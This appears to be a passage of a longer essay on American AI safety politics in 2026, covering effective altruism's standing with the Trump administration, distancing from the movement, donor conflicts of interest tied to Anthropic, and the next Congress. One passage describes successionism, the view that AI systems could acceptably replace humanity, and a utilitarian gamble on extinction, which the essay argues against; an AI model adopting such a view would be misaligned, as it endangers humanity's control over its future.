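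The charge also came from outside the administration. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) described Coxon as a longtime "doomer" who had timed his resignation with the help of an effective altruist network, but accepted that his fear was heartfelt. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic two months before his shares vested, which suggests that he was sincere even if he had help with publicity.

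To avoid all this, Leicht recommended narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists worried about copyright. His favorite example was Encode, which had worked on laws against sexual images of children. But a year later, Wang cited Encode's help with the employees' letter when he argued that effective altruists had coordinated the campaign for a slowdown.

Accusations of astroturfing don't seem to have stopped the advocates in Congress, where members wrote stronger bills after September than before. The accusations may have had more effect on Trump, who was already inclined to believe them.

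### Opposing Trump as a danger to democracy

Some effective altruists think that cooperating with the Trump administration is itself a mistake. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* (2025), on the blog Thing of Things, argues that Trump's subversion of democratic norms was "shockingly rapid". According to the post, leaders elsewhere have usually weakened institutions one at a time, while Trump attacked them all at once. The United States also matters to other countries because, for example, its navy keeps the seas open to trade, and shipping would become much more expensive if it stopped.

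An anonymous contributor to the EA Forum went further in 2025, writing that US democracy was very likely starting to decline. The result might be a "hybrid regime", in which elections continue but the government tilts them and civil liberties don't protect everyone. The contributor feared that opponents would brand foreign aid as unpatriotic and that AI magnates would use the state against safety advocates, and argued that keeping quiet wouldn't help for long because advocacy depends on democracy. Another argument, specific to AI, is that a government that controlled very powerful AI systems might be able to stay in power indefinitely, so longtermists could count permanent dictatorship as an existential risk even if it were unlikely.

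Other effective altruists objected to an earlier, similar argument. One, a self-described libertarian centrist, called it an elaborate rationalization for stopping Trump at all costs and asked for a less partisan analysis. Someone replied that threats to democracy needn't come equally from both parties, and that a candidate who had tried to overturn an election was plainly a threat. Some people agreed that the danger was real but doubted that effective altruists could do much about it. The Harris campaign had raised roughly $2 billion, by one commenter's estimate, and the movement has more programmers than people good at persuading voters.

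Events have supported parts of both positions. "Americanism, not effective altruism" was almost exactly the kind of attack the anonymous contributor had feared. A federal judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech, though an appeals court saw a related case as a contract dispute. But the judge ruled against the government, and Democrats won both houses of Congress two months later. The election results are hard to reconcile with the view that the government had already tilted elections decisively, though they are weaker evidence about 2028.

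Groups that oppose Trump lose access to his administration. A think tank that called him a threat to democracy could hardly expect the White House to discuss model testing with it. American charities also can't legally campaign for or against candidates, so most safety nonprofits couldn't adopt the whole strategy. Individuals and political groups can campaign, but the main AI safety super PACs gave money to Republicans too.

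Anthropic's experience suggests that access depends less on being agreeable than on having something officials need. Amodei publicly agreed with JD Vance and was attacked anyway. White House officials later met him to learn about Mythos while he was suing the government. Few nonprofits have anything comparable to offer. No major AI safety organization has made opposition to Trump its main strategy, so nobody knows whether doing so would win enough support from Democrats to make up for the lost meetings.

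### Leaving effective altruism behind

Advocates could also try to distance themselves from effective altruism, since opponents attack them for the association. The forum user Mjreard, in *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025), described a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now called themselves only "people working on AI safety". They thought the movement had pointed them to the right problem but was no longer useful. They wanted to build large organizations and political alliances without a niche philosophy or moralizing language. Mjreard thought it would be dangerous to take this too far.

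AI safety advocates have a fairly strong political case for leaving effective altruism. A Republican senator can support tests for dangerous models without having an opinion on the movement's other causes, such as shrimp welfare. Many people in AI safety never joined the movement, so they can accurately reject the label.

Distancing themselves from effective altruism does much less for people with well-known ties to it. Amodei says he was never a member, yet eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, called him a key figure in the movement's early days who "now denies any link". Opponents can treat a denial as more evidence of concealment. A new name can't hide where an organization's money comes from either, and it shouldn't. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its grants still appear in critics'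 maps of the field.

Some people saw effective altruism as a legacy movement that would fade away, while others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. William MacAskill, one of its founders, argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that it should instead help society through the arrival of human-level AI and work on problems that most AI safety groups neglect, including the concentration of power, AI persuasion and the welfare of AI systems. There is a good case for this, since a movement that looks for neglected problems ought to move on when a field becomes crowded. The proposal has a political drawback, though, because the memo that circulated in the White House mocked concern for "machine minds" in particular.

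Members who work on other causes have their own reason to want some distance. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former diplomat in West Africa, complained that the public was judging the movement by its loudest minority. Olvera pointed to the movement's work on bed nets and vaccinations and its early funding of campaigns to build more housing. Olvera also wrote that many members, even in AI safety, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but that too few of them were speaking up. Singer was also confident that the movement could defend its name, because most people familiar with its ideas support it. But most Americans aren't familiar with those ideas, and they are likely to hear a slogan about the movement before they hear an explanation of it.

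### Whether effective altruism is too close to the AI companies

Williams (2026) argued for separation on grounds unrelated to pleasing Republicans. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Williams argued that the movement could no longer stand up to the companies it was tied to, that it was "too open to handing the future to AI", and that humanists should lead instead. Administration officials had spent the fall making nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists were trying to hold AI back.

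Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith went from the largest EA-linked funder to Anthropic, and one of Coefficient Giving's science grantmakers went to the OpenAI Foundation. Carlsmith showed the announcement of his move to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it, though he said he was speaking only for himself. People who have worked with a company's staff, or expect to, may find it hard to call for a ban on its product.

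The usual defense of working at Anthropic is that a company building dangerous technology should employ people who take the danger seriously. Coxon and Evan Hubinger also showed that people who work there don't always stay silent. But Hubinger stayed at the company even as he said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Critics can take that as evidence of what one forum commenter called the "Dario Amodei delusion", the belief that superintelligence will be safe if well-meaning people build it.

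Money is a bigger problem than staff. Forum users estimated that Anthropic's founders, employees and EA-linked investors might eventually donate $100 billion to $200 billion. Even the lower figure is about 12 times the little over $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. People joined AI companies because of the movement's ideas, some became rich, and their donations could now support the groups that evaluate those companies. A nonprofit that hopes for a grant from Anthropic's employees may decide not to study the company, even if nobody tells it to.

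Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has had a policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on safety. He has answered the charge of hypocrisy by saying that AI would have arrived at nearly the same speed without his money. He accepted that the criticism was partly fair, because many investors who each reason this way can together speed up AI.

Donors can reduce their conflict of interest without giving up the money. They can sell their shares soon, commit the proceeds irrevocably and let somebody independent choose the grants. In the discussion under Carlsmith's announcement, one commenter had legally pledged half of their equity in an employer to charity. Another thought Carlsmith might have done better to refuse shares to reassure outsiders, but doubted that refusing them would do much to protect his judgment. That seems right, since salary, friends and status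 can bias people too. Grantees can also refuse the money, as the model evaluator METR does. The founders can revoke their pledges, so for now much of the promised money depends on the continued goodwill of people who own the company.

Williams's charge about handing over control refers to successionism, the view that AI systems could be acceptable successors to humanity. AI Frontiers also published *Suicidal Compassion*, in which Dan Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce, whoever experiences it. Suppose a future run by AIs could contain 100 times as much happiness as a human one. Someone who cared only about expected happiness would prefer a 2% chance of that future, with a 98% chance of a lifeless universe, to a guaranteed human future.

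Few people would accept this gamble, and effective altruism doesn't require it. Many members aren't strict utilitarians, and nobody knows whether an AI can be happy. Even a strict utilitarian has a reason to wait, because humanity could create happy AIs later if it survives but couldn't reverse its own extinction. The movement has also spent far more on preventing human extinction than on planning for successors. Still, a few influential people inside an AI company could do harm by acting on such a view, even if most effective altruists reject it. Voters might reasonably want to know whether the people building superintelligence think humanity should remain in charge.

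### The next Congress

In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* (2026), Leicht predicted that after the midterms, members of both parties would study the polls and campaign spending and decide they couldn't face another election without acting on AI. So far the prediction looks more accurate for Democrats, since only one Republican is sponsoring any of the main frontier AI bills. Congress will begin to test it in January.

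He also thought campaign money could help keep AI from becoming a partisan issue before 2028. But he warned in *The Flood* (2026) that money can discredit a cause if it flows "too narrowly and visibly", and noted that industry spending had already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. Public First's support for candidates in both parties was consistent with his advice to spread money broadly, but its $15 million for Bores was not.

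Advocates now face a choice similar to the one they made in 2023. Democrats will run the committees and are offering much of what advocates want, but a bill that only Democrats support will fail in the Senate or be vetoed by Trump, and it could persuade more Republicans that AI safety is a Democratic cause. If advocates instead wait for enough Republicans to join, they may get a narrow testing law or nothing before 2029. Advocates who expect superintelligence before then have the least reason to wait, but they would also be hurt most by getting another rule that the next president can cancel.
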